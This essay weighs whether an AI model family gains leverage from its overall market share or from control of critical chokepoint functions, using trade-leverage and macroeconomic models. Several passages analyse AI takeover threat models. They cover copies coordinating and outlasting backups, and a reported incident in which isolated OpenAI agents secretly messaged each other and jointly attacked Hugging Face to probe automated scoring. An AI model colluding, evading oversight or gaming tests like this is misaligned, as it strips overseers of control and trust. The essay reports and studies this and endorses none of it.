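# Overall market share or control of critical functions: what would give an AI model family leverage?

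## What is leverage here, and what are the two answers?

A model family is a set of AI models from one developer that share training methods and much of their behaviour, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The provider is the company that runs a family and sells access to it. A few families now do a growing share of the world's AI work, including writing and checking software, answering customers, drafting contracts and watching computer networks for intruders. That position could give somebody power over the people who rely on these models. One way to judge that power is by a family's share of all AI work. Another is by whether the family runs a few functions, perhaps quite small ones, that people cannot do without.

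Two invented families illustrate the difference. The broad family does about 40% of all AI work, in translation, coding, customer service and office tasks that rival families also do. The payments family does under 3% of all AI work, but it approves or declines nearly all card payments while the customer waits at the till.

If the broad family stops working, a great many people are disrupted. Most of them can switch to a rival, though the rivals may lack the computing capacity to take on so many customers at once. If the payments family stops working, shops cannot take cards, and people without cash cannot buy food or petrol. Losing the payments family therefore looks worse, at least for the first few days.

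Now suppose that neither stops, but one of them secretly works badly for six months. Intuition is less reliable here. If a payments system refused good cards or allowed theft, bank statements would show it and customers would complain, though it could also do something subtler, such as blocking one in ten donations to a particular political party. The broad family could leave small weaknesses in the software of thousands of companies, or tilt the advice in millions of documents, and perhaps nobody would compare the cases. So the family that is more dangerous when it stops may not be the more dangerous one when it works badly in secret.

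The broad family has the larger aggregate share, which is the fraction of all AI work that one model family does. The payments family has a very high control share of card authorisation, a control share being the fraction of one particular function that one model family does. Card authorisation in this story is also a chokepoint function, which means both that much other activity depends on it and that users cannot replace it quickly if its operator stops or misuses it. Machine translation doesn't meet the second condition, because the millions of people who rely on it can switch to another translator in a minute. Cataloguing a museum's beetles doesn't meet the first, because even if only one AI can do it, very little else depends on it.

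Overall market share can look quite different depending on whether it is measured by spending, users, tasks or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, which developers do not release for others to run, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue.

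### The gap between having a service and losing it

Leverage is the ability to make others accept a loss or a demand because refusing would hurt them more, or to seriously harm them from a position they rely on. Economists have studied the bargaining half of that definition mostly for countries. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) model a powerful state that wants something from a weaker one. The weaker state compares what it has if it complies (its inside option) with what it has left if it refuses (its outside option). It gives in only if complying leaves it no worse off than refusing, a condition they call the participation constraint. The gap between the two options therefore limits what anyone can demand.

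Suppose a hospital gets a net benefit of $100,000 a month from an AI service that reads scans. Without the service, it would bring back older software and hire agency radiologists, which would preserve $80,000 of that benefit. The hospital would therefore accept demands from the provider that cost it less than the $20,000 difference, and would drop the service if they cost more. If the hospital then scrapped the old software and lost touch with the agency, losing the service would leave it with only $10,000 of benefit. The difference would grow to $90,000, even though the service had not improved, because the hospital's fallback had become worse. A fallback is another model, older software or human staff that can take over a function and has been tested in doing so.

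Leverage also depends on replacement time, which is how long users need to restore a function by other means after its usual operator has gone. The gap may be enormous during those days or months and modest afterwards. Even if all of a provider's customers could switch within a week, the provider can still demand a lot from a customer that could not survive a week without the function.

Leverage can be used to demand things other than money. Clayton and colleagues complain that economists too often equate economic power with monopoly power, the ability to charge more than a thing costs to make. They point out that a powerful state may instead want a change of policy or a transfer of technology. Similarly, an AI provider could ask for a customer's data or a regulator's silence. It could also gain leverage by offering a benefit and threatening to take it back.

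In their model, a threat to cut off supplies hurts more when the target spends a larger share of its budget on those supplies and when it has more trouble replacing them. The usual measure of this second factor is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when users can easily replace one input with another and near zero when they hardly can. Both size and replaceability count, so theory alone does not settle the question. The share in their formula is a share of the *target's* spending, not the threatener's share of a world market. A provider with 3% of all AI work may receive half of a particular bank's AI budget. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recalls an older argument that a country's dependence comes down to how well it could find substitutes, as both buyer and seller, if a trade relation ended. According to that paper, the argument came without any calculation of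 the substitution or its consequences.

Carrying out a threat also hurts whoever made it. A state that stops selling to a target has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, and the target may guess that it will back down. Clayton and colleagues note that a state which deals with many targets may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, so that the others believe the next one. The broad family's provider would lose an enormous income by stopping service everywhere, so a threat to do that is hard to believe. A threat to cut off one customer or one country is more believable because the provider would lose less revenue.

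### Who could hold it, and what they would need

Saying that a model family "has leverage" is imprecise, because somebody or something has to be able to use the family's position. The three candidates have rather different requirements.

One possible holder of leverage is the model itself, if its aims diverged from those of the people who operate it. Thousands of copies running for different customers would have to work toward the same goals, either because they communicate or because the same training gave them the same aims. They would also need some protection against the provider switching the model off and going back to an older one. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an extreme case in which autonomous systems decide how most resources are used and might deceive and outmanoeuvre the humans nominally in charge until those humans are figureheads. That scenario assumes AI throughout the economy.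 A model that authorises card payments and does little else would have far fewer ways of protecting itself, although it could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it.

The provider has an easier time because it already controls access to the model. Other companies' software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider can change that interface, its price or its terms. Such changes can disrupt customers even if the provider intends no harm. When OpenAI changed the endpoints for GPT-3.5, the addresses at which other programs called that model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings. To use this dependence to make demands, the provider would need customers with poor fallbacks and a threat it could carry out without doing itself too much harm. It would also have to expect that courts and regulators would not step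 in first, though they seem likely to for something like card payments.

A government, or an insider, can hold leverage by commanding the provider. The government needs legal authority over the company and a company that obeys, but it does not need to build or understand a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order came three days after the launch, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). The government cited national security and, on Anthropic's account, was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It was not bargaining with the models' users, so the episode is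 evidence that a government can command a provider, but only indirect evidence of leverage.

The insider has no such authority and would need both privileged access and weak oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased models, imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the next system and begin to use it for their own ends. It also raises the possibility that governments could come to depend on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations, and that power could shift without anyone having planned it.

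### Stopping openly and misbehaving quietly

Withdrawal means openly stopping or restricting a service, or threatening to. Covert misuse means continuing to perform a function while secretly doing it badly or for another end. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a register of critical functions, which its *National Critical Functions* defines by the debilitating effect of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". This definition can include both withdrawal and covert misuse, because withdrawal causes disruption and covert misuse is close to corruption.

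After a withdrawal, users know on the first day that something is wrong and switch to their fallbacks, so most of the damage occurs within the replacement time. During covert misuse, nobody has a reason to use the fallbacks, and the damage continues until somebody notices. An excellent backup system makes a bank fairly safe from a withdrawal, but it may not protect the bank at all from a payments model that secretly favours fraudsters.

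A demand also works only if the target knows what will happen if it refuses. Covert misuse therefore mostly falls under the second half of the definition of leverage, direct harm, unless the holder later reveals what it has done and uses it for blackmail. The three possible holders would probably make different choices. A government can order a withdrawal publicly, but a misaligned model gains little from openly refusing to work while its operators can still replace it, and has more reason to keep working and hide what it is doing.

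### The share answer, the chokepoint answer and a third view

The share answer starts from the observation that institutions treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests because they ran on human work, and that this tie weakens as AI replaces people in almost every role, even if no AI system seeks power. Strikes, for example, lose their force when an employer can use AI instead of the strikers. This can happen because of the amount of work AI does, even if no single function is indispensable. The paper's argument concerns AI as a whole, so a defender of the share answer has to add that one family might do most of the work. Much of what people lose could then pass to that family or to whoever commands it. Korinek and Vipra, in a paper on competition in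 AI markets, discuss a related worry that market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable.

Defenders of the chokepoint answer reply that a model family has power when its customers lack alternatives. They can draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit the hubs of economic networks, such as the clearing of dollar payments. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) summarises their work as showing that a state with authority over a hub can deny others access to it or extract information from what passes through. If several routes exist, nobody holds a chokepoint. On this account, the broad family's 40% gives it little leverage as long as its customers can go elsewhere, while the payments family's 3% is alarming. The argument assumes that rivals have enough capacity and could take over the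 work soon enough, which is a lot to assume when they have never had to do it.

Someone could also care about a family's share of each function but see no point in adding the shares up. An aggregate share of 40% might combine 90% of code review with 5% of translation, and only the separate figures would show where the danger lies. Even a high control share might be harmless if users could leave easily. Similarly, an OECD brief on AI markets in general says that current concentration matters, but so does whether the markets stay open to challenge, which requires low switching costs and limited gatekeeping. But looking at each function separately misses the risk that a family can stop working in all of them at once. Programmers, call centres and law firms would then all turn to the same few rivals at the same time, and a family that users could replace in any one function might prove irreplaceable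 across all of them. How much weight to give the total depends largely on how serious that problem is.

The choice between these answers affects which family a rule would restrict. Suppose a government capped every family at 30% of all AI work. The broad family would have to give up a quarter of its business, mostly in tasks that rivals already do, while the payments family could still grow tenfold. A rule that no family may perform more than half of any chokepoint function would instead leave the broad family alone and force the payments family to share its work.

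The same split affects the standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The payments family adds fewer than 9 points in a market defined as all AI work, while a family with a 95% control share adds 9,025 in a market defined as one function. Clayton and colleagues note that the economist Albert Hirschman proposed such an index in a 1945 book to measure how far concentrated trade made countries dependent on one another, and that it has since been used largely to measure the concentration of firms in a market. Hirschman's original question was much closer to the one about AI, but using the index still requires choosing which market to measure.

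A limit on particular functions needs a list of them, and the existing lists are coarse. CISA's list includes generating electricity, supplying water, and payment, clearing and settlement, which are natural candidates. It also includes "Research and Development" and providing information technology products and services. Nearly all AI work would fit under that last entry, so a regulator who used the list unchanged would come close to capping total share.

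## Why might a model family's overall share be what matters?

A cap on total share is practical because a regulator could apply it without a list of critical functions. That alone would be a poor reason to restrict a company, and the better reasons are about power. A family that does a large part of all AI work has many copies running, and institutions that rely on those copies may stop needing people. Its provider can threaten a customer in several places at once. The family is also likely to be doing something important somewhere, even if nobody planned that or has noticed. These arguments are separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

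### Counting copies

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has just trained one has the computers to run a huge number of copies. One estimate of that number, in circulation since 2022, assumes that around 2036 somebody trains a model that can do almost anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years, of running time for one copy. The same amount of computation could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

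The world has roughly 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6% of that number. They would have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as engineers and traders. They could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run each copy more cheaply, which might take their number into the billions. On this argument, AI could overpower humanity without superhuman intelligence, since ordinary human ability might be enough if this many copies had it and all worked toward the same end. People could try switching off the servers, but by then the copies might have persuaded or paid somebody to rent other servers for them.

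Some of the inputs are uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. At 2021 prices the training run would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so the scenario depends on computing becoming much cheaper. A company that rented its computers might spend its entire budget on training and have little left to run copies, though a model this useful would presumably attract more money.

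Critics have mostly questioned whether a large number of copies would translate into power. A manager who received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and stop people from duplicating each other's work. A thousand researchers may be harder to manage than a million drones watching a city. A new medicine still needs clinical trials and a regulator's approval, however many copies worked on the design. Rivals might have a similar model within six months to two years, and governments would probably intervene in the meantime. These seem like good reasons to doubt that 300 million copies would be 300 million times as useful as one. They don't refute the broader worry, since far fewer copies might be enough.

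Another difficulty with using this argument to defend aggregate share is that the calculation counts copies that somebody *could* run, while aggregate share measures the work customers have handed over. By the same reasoning, even a single escaped copy could multiply if people had left most of the world's computers free of advanced AI, and the family's initial share would then hardly matter.

Share matters more if other families would take the humans' side. A family with 90% of all copies would then face little opposition from other AI systems, while a family with 30% would face more than twice as many copies as its own. But it is unclear whether the other families would oppose it, and the people most worried about these numbers tend to count all AI systems together against all humans.

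### Needing people less

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence as institutions stop needing them, and copies of a model would not have to plot together for this to happen. Governments, for example, need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Soldiers can refuse to shoot at a crowd, and officials can stall. The paper draws a comparison with rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on taxpayers, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and used AI for policing could be in the same position.

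Workers could lose their leverage without handing over a critical function on any particular day. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the original work in every occupation each year. A general strike would still cause disruption for the first few years, but after ten years it would stop nothing, since AI would be doing all of that work. This is probably the purest case of overall share being what matters, because someone tracking a list of critical functions might notice nothing unusual at any stage.

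Redistribution would not easily solve this problem. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence over what happens. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for a long time.

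Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people lose influence to AI include feedback that worsens the loss but none that restrains it. Societies argue, organise and fight over new technology, and they often act on expected changes before those changes arrive. A rumour of failure can cause a run on even a sound bank. Similarly, serious conflict could break out because people expect to lose influence to AI, even while they still have plenty. Jedlička does not claim that the resistance would win. He expects developments that branch, reverse or change suddenly, and he includes lock-in among the social mechanisms at work.

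Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that held back would lose ground to those that did not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would resist while their labour, taxes and obedience still gave them leverage. Jedlička's objection makes it much less likely that the process would run smoothly to its end. It is a weaker objection to the idea that overall share matters, because resistance would presumably get harder as AI took over more of the work.

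The argument concerns AI as a whole, so it leaves open how much the share of any *one* family matters. An oil state depends on oil, but it may be able to play one oil company off against another. Suppose that taxes on AI profits provide 60% of a government's revenue. If one family earns half of those profits, 30% of the revenue comes from one provider, and ministers will think hard before they upset it. If ten families earn a tenth each, losing any one of them costs the government 6% of its revenue. Citizens have lost the same amount of influence over their government in both cases, but a single provider has clearly gained much of it only in the first.

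### Threatening several things at once

The case for joint threats applies much more directly to a single provider. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a powerful country, which they call a hegemon, can get foreign firms and governments to do costly things without legal authority over them because it can coordinate threats across otherwise unrelated relationships.

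In one model, a firm orders inputs from two suppliers, receives the goods and can then refuse to pay. The suppliers cannot recover everything in court, so they protect themselves by threatening to stop dealing with a firm that cheats. They can make this threat separately, with each supplier cutting the firm off only if it cheats that supplier, or jointly, with both cutting it off if it cheats either one.

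Write V(A,B) for what future dealings with both suppliers are worth to the firm today, and V(A) or V(B) for what dealings with only one are worth. Under separate threats, three conditions must hold for the firm to pay its bills:

- Its gain from cheating A is no more than V(A,B) − V(B).
- Its gain from cheating B is no more than V(A,B) − V(A).
- Its gain from cheating both is no more than V(A,B).

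If both suppliers threaten to leave when the firm cheats either one, the firm would never cheat just one, since it would lose both anyway. The only remaining condition is that the firm must not gain by cheating both.

Suppose that V(A,B) is $100 million, and that either supplier alone would be worth $70 million because each can partly replace the other. Under separate threats, a firm that cheats one supplier loses $30 million, so each supplier can trust the firm only while the gain from cheating is no more than that. The two limits add up to $60 million. Under a joint threat the total rises to $100 million. The firm benefits because suppliers who trust it will sell it more. The hegemon that organised the joint threat can then demand something in return, up to the value of that benefit.

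The result changes if the firm needs both suppliers to operate. V(A) and V(B) are then zero, and losing either supplier already costs the firm the full $100 million, so joining the threats adds nothing. Joint threats therefore add most when a customer could cope with losing any one service by relying on the others, a case that proponents of the chokepoint answer tend to dismiss.

An AI provider that says "do this or lose our service" is closer to an extension of the model, in which the hegemon also threatens to cut off anyone who rejects its terms. Suppose the broad family's provider sells a bank fraud checks, customer service and software maintenance. The bank keeps a reserve team that can cover for any one of these services, so losing one would cost it $2 million. Losing all three would cost it $15 million, because the team could cover for only one. The provider could get at most $2 million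 for each service by threatening to withdraw them one at a time. If it threatened to withdraw all three together, it could demand nearly $15 million, even though none of them is a chokepoint function.

A hegemon can also use its power to gain more. Clayton and colleagues give the example of the United States wanting more foreign firms to rely on American financial institutions. Wider reliance makes it harder for any one firm to defy the United States. An AI provider could similarly ask customers to stop using a rival's models. Each customer would weigh only its own inconvenience, while the provider would gain from the rival's decline everywhere.

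But the same paper describes limits on joint threats that weaken the case for aggregate share. A joint threat gives the hegemon power over a firm only if it is a "pressure point", meaning that it would raise the firm's profits if the hegemon demanded nothing. Otherwise, in the basic model, the hegemon cannot demand anything from that firm. Replaceability matters for joint threats as well as single ones. If a bank could replace ten services overnight, selling all ten would give a company little leverage over it.

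As with spending, the strength of a joint threat depends on how many things a single target would lose. A family could do 40% of the world's AI work by selling one service to each of a million companies, but its provider could then threaten each company with the loss of only that service. A government might not need a large family, because it could combine the withdrawal of a fairly small AI service with restrictions on computer chips and on access to the dollar system. Many replaceable services can add up to a serious loss if they are withdrawn together, but the number of services each customer buys from the same source would measure this better than a family's share of all AI work.

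### Being somewhere important by chance

Card payments are an obvious critical function, but others may be much harder to spot. Suppose a volunteer uses AI to maintain a small program that converts date formats, and the booking systems of half a country's hospitals turn out to rely on it. No regulator has listed the program as critical. A model family that does a large share of the world's AI work is more likely to be the one maintaining it.

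For a crude estimate of the effect, suppose there are 20 such posts, and each goes to a family with a probability equal to its aggregate share, independently of the others. A family with share *s* then has a probability of 1 − (1 − *s*)²⁰ of holding at least one, which is 46% for a share of 3% and almost 100% for a share of 40%. Because even the small family's chance is surprisingly high, the average number of posts held is more informative. It is 0.6 for the small family and 8 for the large one. Capping the large family's share at 30% would reduce its average only to 6.

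Operators don't assign critical work at random. The payments family does one of the most sensitive jobs there is because its developer built it for that. A power company may have security rules that exclude the most popular models, in which case a family's overall share overstates its presence there. Or all the power companies may copy each other and pick the same family, in which case the share understates it. Overall share is useful here mainly when nobody knows which models do the critical work. Once somebody has found the date converter and checked which model maintains it, the family's share of translation or coding adds nothing to what they know about that job.

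A model family that performs a critical function also can't necessarily exploit it. If neither the model nor its provider knows that hospitals rely on the date converter, neither can use that reliance for blackmail, although a careless change could still cause chaos. A widely used family has more opportunities to discover such dependencies because it works inside many organisations. This advantage would be greatest if its copies could share what they found.

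### Can many copies act as one?

The argument so far treats a model family as a single unit. That assumption is mostly harmless if the provider or a government holds the leverage, because the provider can restrict every copy at once. It matters much more if the model itself is supposed to hold the leverage, because a hundred million copies that each do what their own customer asks have no common demand.

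Copies of a model could perhaps act like a workforce. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and the episode suggested that staff can have a lot of influence over an AI company's management. Model copies might one day do as much of the company's work as those employees, but they would still find it harder to strike, because the company could delete the strikers and restore the model from a backup. For the strike to continue, the restored copies would have to join it, or it would have to rely mainly on human supporters.

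In June 2026, a sceptic could add that copies had little hope of organising, because they could not easily reach one another or make sure their goals lasted. The most realistic protest seemed to be a model persuading a few well-known bloggers to call for a boycott of the company. Even a successful boycott might backfire, since companies would probably respond by training more obedient models.

The point about communication has since needed correcting. By then, a significant number of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own) had apparently been exchanging messages for about a month without any human detecting it. The argument about backups doesn't depend on this point, so it still holds.

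Much better evidence on coordination comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The vast majority of the agents active in these exchanges at the height of the attack took part in it, so it would be wrong to count the other 500 as refusals.

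METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to take part in experiments that gathered information for the group. Large groups usually have a problem with free-riders, who enjoy the results and leave the work to others. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that these agents did not free-ride and were often keen to help their peers even when doing so did not particularly benefit their own task. She was one of the investigators, though she gives her interpretation as a personal view.

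So it is no longer plausible that large numbers of copies cannot coordinate. Whether they would have lasting common aims is less clear. These agents shared an aim because of the test, which gave many of them impossible tasks, and they wanted a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scoring worked. Copies that work for two competing law firms have no such reason to help each other. The activity also wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so nobody knows whether they would have kept working together for months or tried to survive being shut down.

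METR's evidence is also incomplete, as it mostly covers less than a week of activity and misses a small fraction of the communication. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these were often unreliable. That is a reason for some caution about what the agents under investigation were trying to do, but less of a reason to doubt that hundreds of them acted together.

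How well backups would protect a company depends on where the copies' common aim came from. If they had picked it up from each other's messages, restoring the model would remove it, because the restored copies would not have read those messages. If training had produced the aim, every backup of that model would contain it too. The provider would have to go back to an older model, which might lack abilities that customers relied on. In July the immediate aim came from the test, but the copies' readiness to help one another presumably came from training, so fresh copies would probably have it too.

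All the agents in the test were OpenAI's, although they ran on several different models, so the incident can't show whether a rival family's agents would have stayed out. A family's share is a reasonable measure of how many agents could act together if only those with similar training cooperate this readily. But if Claude or Gemini agents would have joined in as readily, any one family's share understates that number, and splitting the market between several providers would give less protection than it seems to.

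## Does a supplier's share of output predict the damage from losing it?

The simplest way to predict which company's failure would do the most damage to the economy is to rank companies by how much they sell. Under some conditions this gives the right answer, even though it ignores whether customers could buy the same thing elsewhere. That result is probably the best economic argument for judging AI families by their size.

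### Why sales might be enough

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about what happens to a whole economy when one producer becomes more or less productive:

d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Here Y is the economy's total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i (how much it makes from given inputs), and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. A small change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change, so if a producer whose sales equal 4% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by 0.04%. The size of this fall doesn't depend on how hard the product is to replace or which industries use it.

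A supplier's share of output predicts the damage from a small loss because prices reflect what a little more or less of each input is worth to buyers. A bakery keeps buying electricity until the last dollar it spends adds only about a dollar to the value of its bread, and it does the same with flour and delivery vans. Losing a dollar's worth of any of these therefore costs the bakery about a dollar, as long as it loses only a little. If the power supply shrinks slightly, people cut the least valuable uses first, such as garden lights, and hospitals stay open.

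If the theorem held for AI, each family's importance would be proportional to its revenue, so the broad family would matter more than the payments family and a list of critical functions would add nothing. It would also be better to measure share by spending than by tokens or users. But λ is a family's sales as a share of GDP, which is much smaller than its share of the AI market. If AI sales came to 2% of GDP and one family had 40% of them, its λ would be 0.8%. A 10% drop in its productivity would then reduce total output by about 0.08%.

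The theorem requires an efficient economy, in which every producer takes market prices as given and charges what one more unit costs to make. In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, Baqaee (2025) explains that monopoly power and taxes break this condition. A product's sales then no longer reflect what an extra unit is worth, and total output can change just because workers and machines move between firms. In such an economy, substitution and supply chains matter even when the shock is small.

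An AI provider with 40% of the market probably has some power over its prices, so the assumption of perfect competition is doubtful here. It seems doubtful even for ordinary factories. Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lost 1% of their suppliers, their unit costs rose by about 0.3% of total variable costs. Under perfect competition, their costs would not have risen, because they could have switched to an equally good supplier at the same price.

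The theorem also assumes a small shock, which is a bigger problem for applying it to a model family that stops working.

### Electricity and Walmart

The US electricity industry and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*). Hulten's theorem implies that the same drop in productivity would do equal damage in either. But Baqaee and Farhi show that losing a large part of the electricity supply would be far worse than a similar loss at Walmart, as most people would expect.

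In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), Baqaee puts electricity and Walmart each at close to 3% of spending, but describes their shares moving in opposite directions when supply is disrupted. As electricity gets scarcer, people first switch off garden lights, then have to switch off lifts and refrigerators. The price rises by a larger percentage than the quantity falls, so electricity's share of spending grows. When something goes badly wrong at Walmart, shoppers go to another supermarket and Walmart's share shrinks.

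The theorem treats λ as fixed, but a large shock changes it. Baqaee and Farhi prove that the correction to Hulten's formula depends on how much it changes. For a large shock, they average the producer's sales share before and after:

Δ log Y ≈ ½ (λ before + λ after) × Δ log Aᵢ

They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Crude oil sales rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and by 1980 oil production was about 13% below its earlier trend. Multiplying the original share by the fall in production gives an estimated loss of world output of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, raises the estimate to 0.61%. The 13% is a rough estimate, but using the average share multiplies the estimated loss by about 2.6 whatever the size of the shock.

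Even the larger figure is well under 1% of world output, which may surprise people who think of oil as the classic chokepoint. It leaves out knock-on effects on employment and investment, which Baqaee and Farhi expect would make the loss larger.

How much a product's sales share rises depends partly on the elasticity of substitution and partly on who uses the product. Consumers can escape an energy shortage by buying more from industries that don't need energy, unless every industry needs it. An AI function can be unavoidable in the same way. A model family that checks the security of nearly all software affects even people who have never bought an AI service, because their bank, doctor and electricity company all rely on software.

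Baqaee and Farhi also simulated the US economy with 88 industries. They found that a large loss of productivity in oil and gas did much more damage than an equal loss in retail, which has a similar sales share. Construction has a larger sales share than oil and gas, and small shocks to it did more harm, as Hulten's theorem implies. But when the shocks were very large, those to oil and gas did more harm.

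A family's share could be a good guide to the damage if its models became slightly slower or more expensive, but a poor one if they vanished. One way to tell in advance whether a family is more like electricity or Walmart is to imagine that it could suddenly serve only half its customers. It resembles electricity if customers would bid against each other until the provider earned more than before, and Walmart if they would switch to a rival.

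### Halving an input

The size of the effect is easiest to see in an example. Take an input whose sales equal 4% of GDP and suppose that its supply halves overnight. Nobody can move workers or machines to make more of it, so the economy has to manage with half as much of this input and the same amount of everything else. Write θ for the elasticity of substitution, and assume that it stays constant. Baqaee and Farhi's formula for output, as a fraction of what it was before, is then:

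[0.04 × 0.5^((θ−1)/θ) + 0.96]^(θ/(θ−1))

- **θ = 5 (easy to replace).** The inner exponent is 0.8, and 0.5 to the power 0.8 is 0.574. The bracket comes to 0.04 × 0.574 + 0.96 = 0.983. Raising that to the power 1.25 gives 0.979, so output falls by 2.1%.
- **θ = 1.** The formula would require dividing by zero, but as θ approaches 1 the result approaches 0.5 to the power 0.04. That is 0.973, so output falls by 2.7%.
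- **θ = 0.1 (very hard to replace).** The inner exponent is −9, and 0.5 to the power −9 is 512. The bracket comes to 0.04 × 512 + 0.96 = 21.44. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.711, so output falls by 29%.

If the input's share stays the same, reducing the elasticity from 5 to 1 hardly changes the loss, while reducing it from 1 to 0.1 makes the loss more than ten times as large. A regulator therefore needs to find the AI services that users could hardly replace at all, but doesn't need to know whether they could replace the others easily or only fairly easily.

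Share still matters. If an input's sales are 0.4% of GDP instead of 4%, halving its supply reduces output by 0.2% at an elasticity of 5 and by 11.6% at an elasticity of 0.1. A tenth of the share therefore means about a tenth of the damage when the input is easy to replace, much as Hulten's theorem implies, but two fifths of the damage when it is very hard to replace. A cap on share would reduce the danger from a chokepoint, but by much less than its supporters might expect.

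The 29% loss in the example assumes that no adjustment is possible. If the people who make the input become half as productive but others can join them immediately, Baqaee and Farhi's formula gives a loss of only about 3.7% at an elasticity of 0.1, because moving some 3% of the workforce makes up most of the shortage. The difference between the two losses comes entirely from how quickly people can change jobs.

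For AI services, the equivalent is how quickly rivals can move computing capacity to the work that matters most. This could be faster than retraining workers, since chips used to write advertisements for one customer can be used to review code for another. But the replacement model would also need access to the customer's systems, and somebody would have to test it. That could take weeks, during which the economy would be closer to the 29% case.

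A withdrawal can also remove much more than half of an input. If the whole input disappears and nothing adjusts, the formula gives a 5% loss of output at an elasticity of 5 and a total loss at an elasticity of 1 or below. The total loss is not realistic, since people would find some way to carry on without most things that make up 4% of the economy. But it does suggest that how much of a function users can keep going on the first day is extremely important. A clumsy fallback that handles half the work could be far more valuable than its quality suggests.

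### Losing one family or the whole function

Products from different industries usually complement each other, while firms within an industry can usually replace each other. A car factory can't use more steel to make up for missing electricity, but it can buy its steel from another mill. Baqaee and Farhi point out that a large negative shock therefore does more damage than Hulten's theorem predicts from sales when it hits a whole industry, and less when it hits one firm.

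The same distinction applies to model families. If one of five families that review code stops, the loss resembles the closure of one steel mill, but if a single family reviews all the code, its withdrawal resembles the loss of steel. The two families could earn the same revenue, because a fifth of a large function may bring in as much as all of a small one. This is a serious problem for the view that overall market share gives a family leverage, at least when the leverage comes from withdrawal.

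But losing one family among several is a minor event only if the others can take over its work. Suppose that code review makes up 4% of the economy, that its elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.1, and that five families each do a fifth of it equally well. If one stops and the other four have enough spare capacity, output barely changes. If they have none, a fifth of all code review is missing and output falls by about 2.5%. That loss is about three times the family's own sales, which are 0.8% of GDP. Five companies that sell code review under different names count as only one supplier if they all rent the same model.

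A family with a large aggregate share might fail in several functions at once, and adding up the damage from each failure can overstate the total. Suppose that two inputs each have a 4% share in the economy with an elasticity of 0.1. Halving one of them cuts output by 29%, while halving both at the same time cuts it by 34%, because either shortage alone already slows much of the production that the other would interrupt.

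Adding up the damage from losing each family separately can also understate the damage from losing them together. If two families serve as each other's fallback, losing one may do very little damage, but losing both may stop the function. The same can happen if one family is the fallback for a dozen functions that other families normally perform. Its share of output would not reflect that role, because it would do almost none of this work on an ordinary day.

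### Germany without Russian gas

Anyone can get these calculations to show a disaster by choosing an elasticity close to zero. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was a real test, because many people had thought the country could not do without it.

Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia. Gas accounted for only about 1% of national spending, but factories needed it to make glass and chemicals, which other factories needed. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, asked whether Germany knowingly wanted to destroy its entire economy.

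In March 2022 the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, including Baqaee, forecast that losing Russian gas would leave German output 1% to 3% lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been. The German chancellor called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of between 6% and 12.7%. Germany's central bank estimated a loss of up to 5.1%, so it would be unfair to attribute every gloomy forecast to lobbying.

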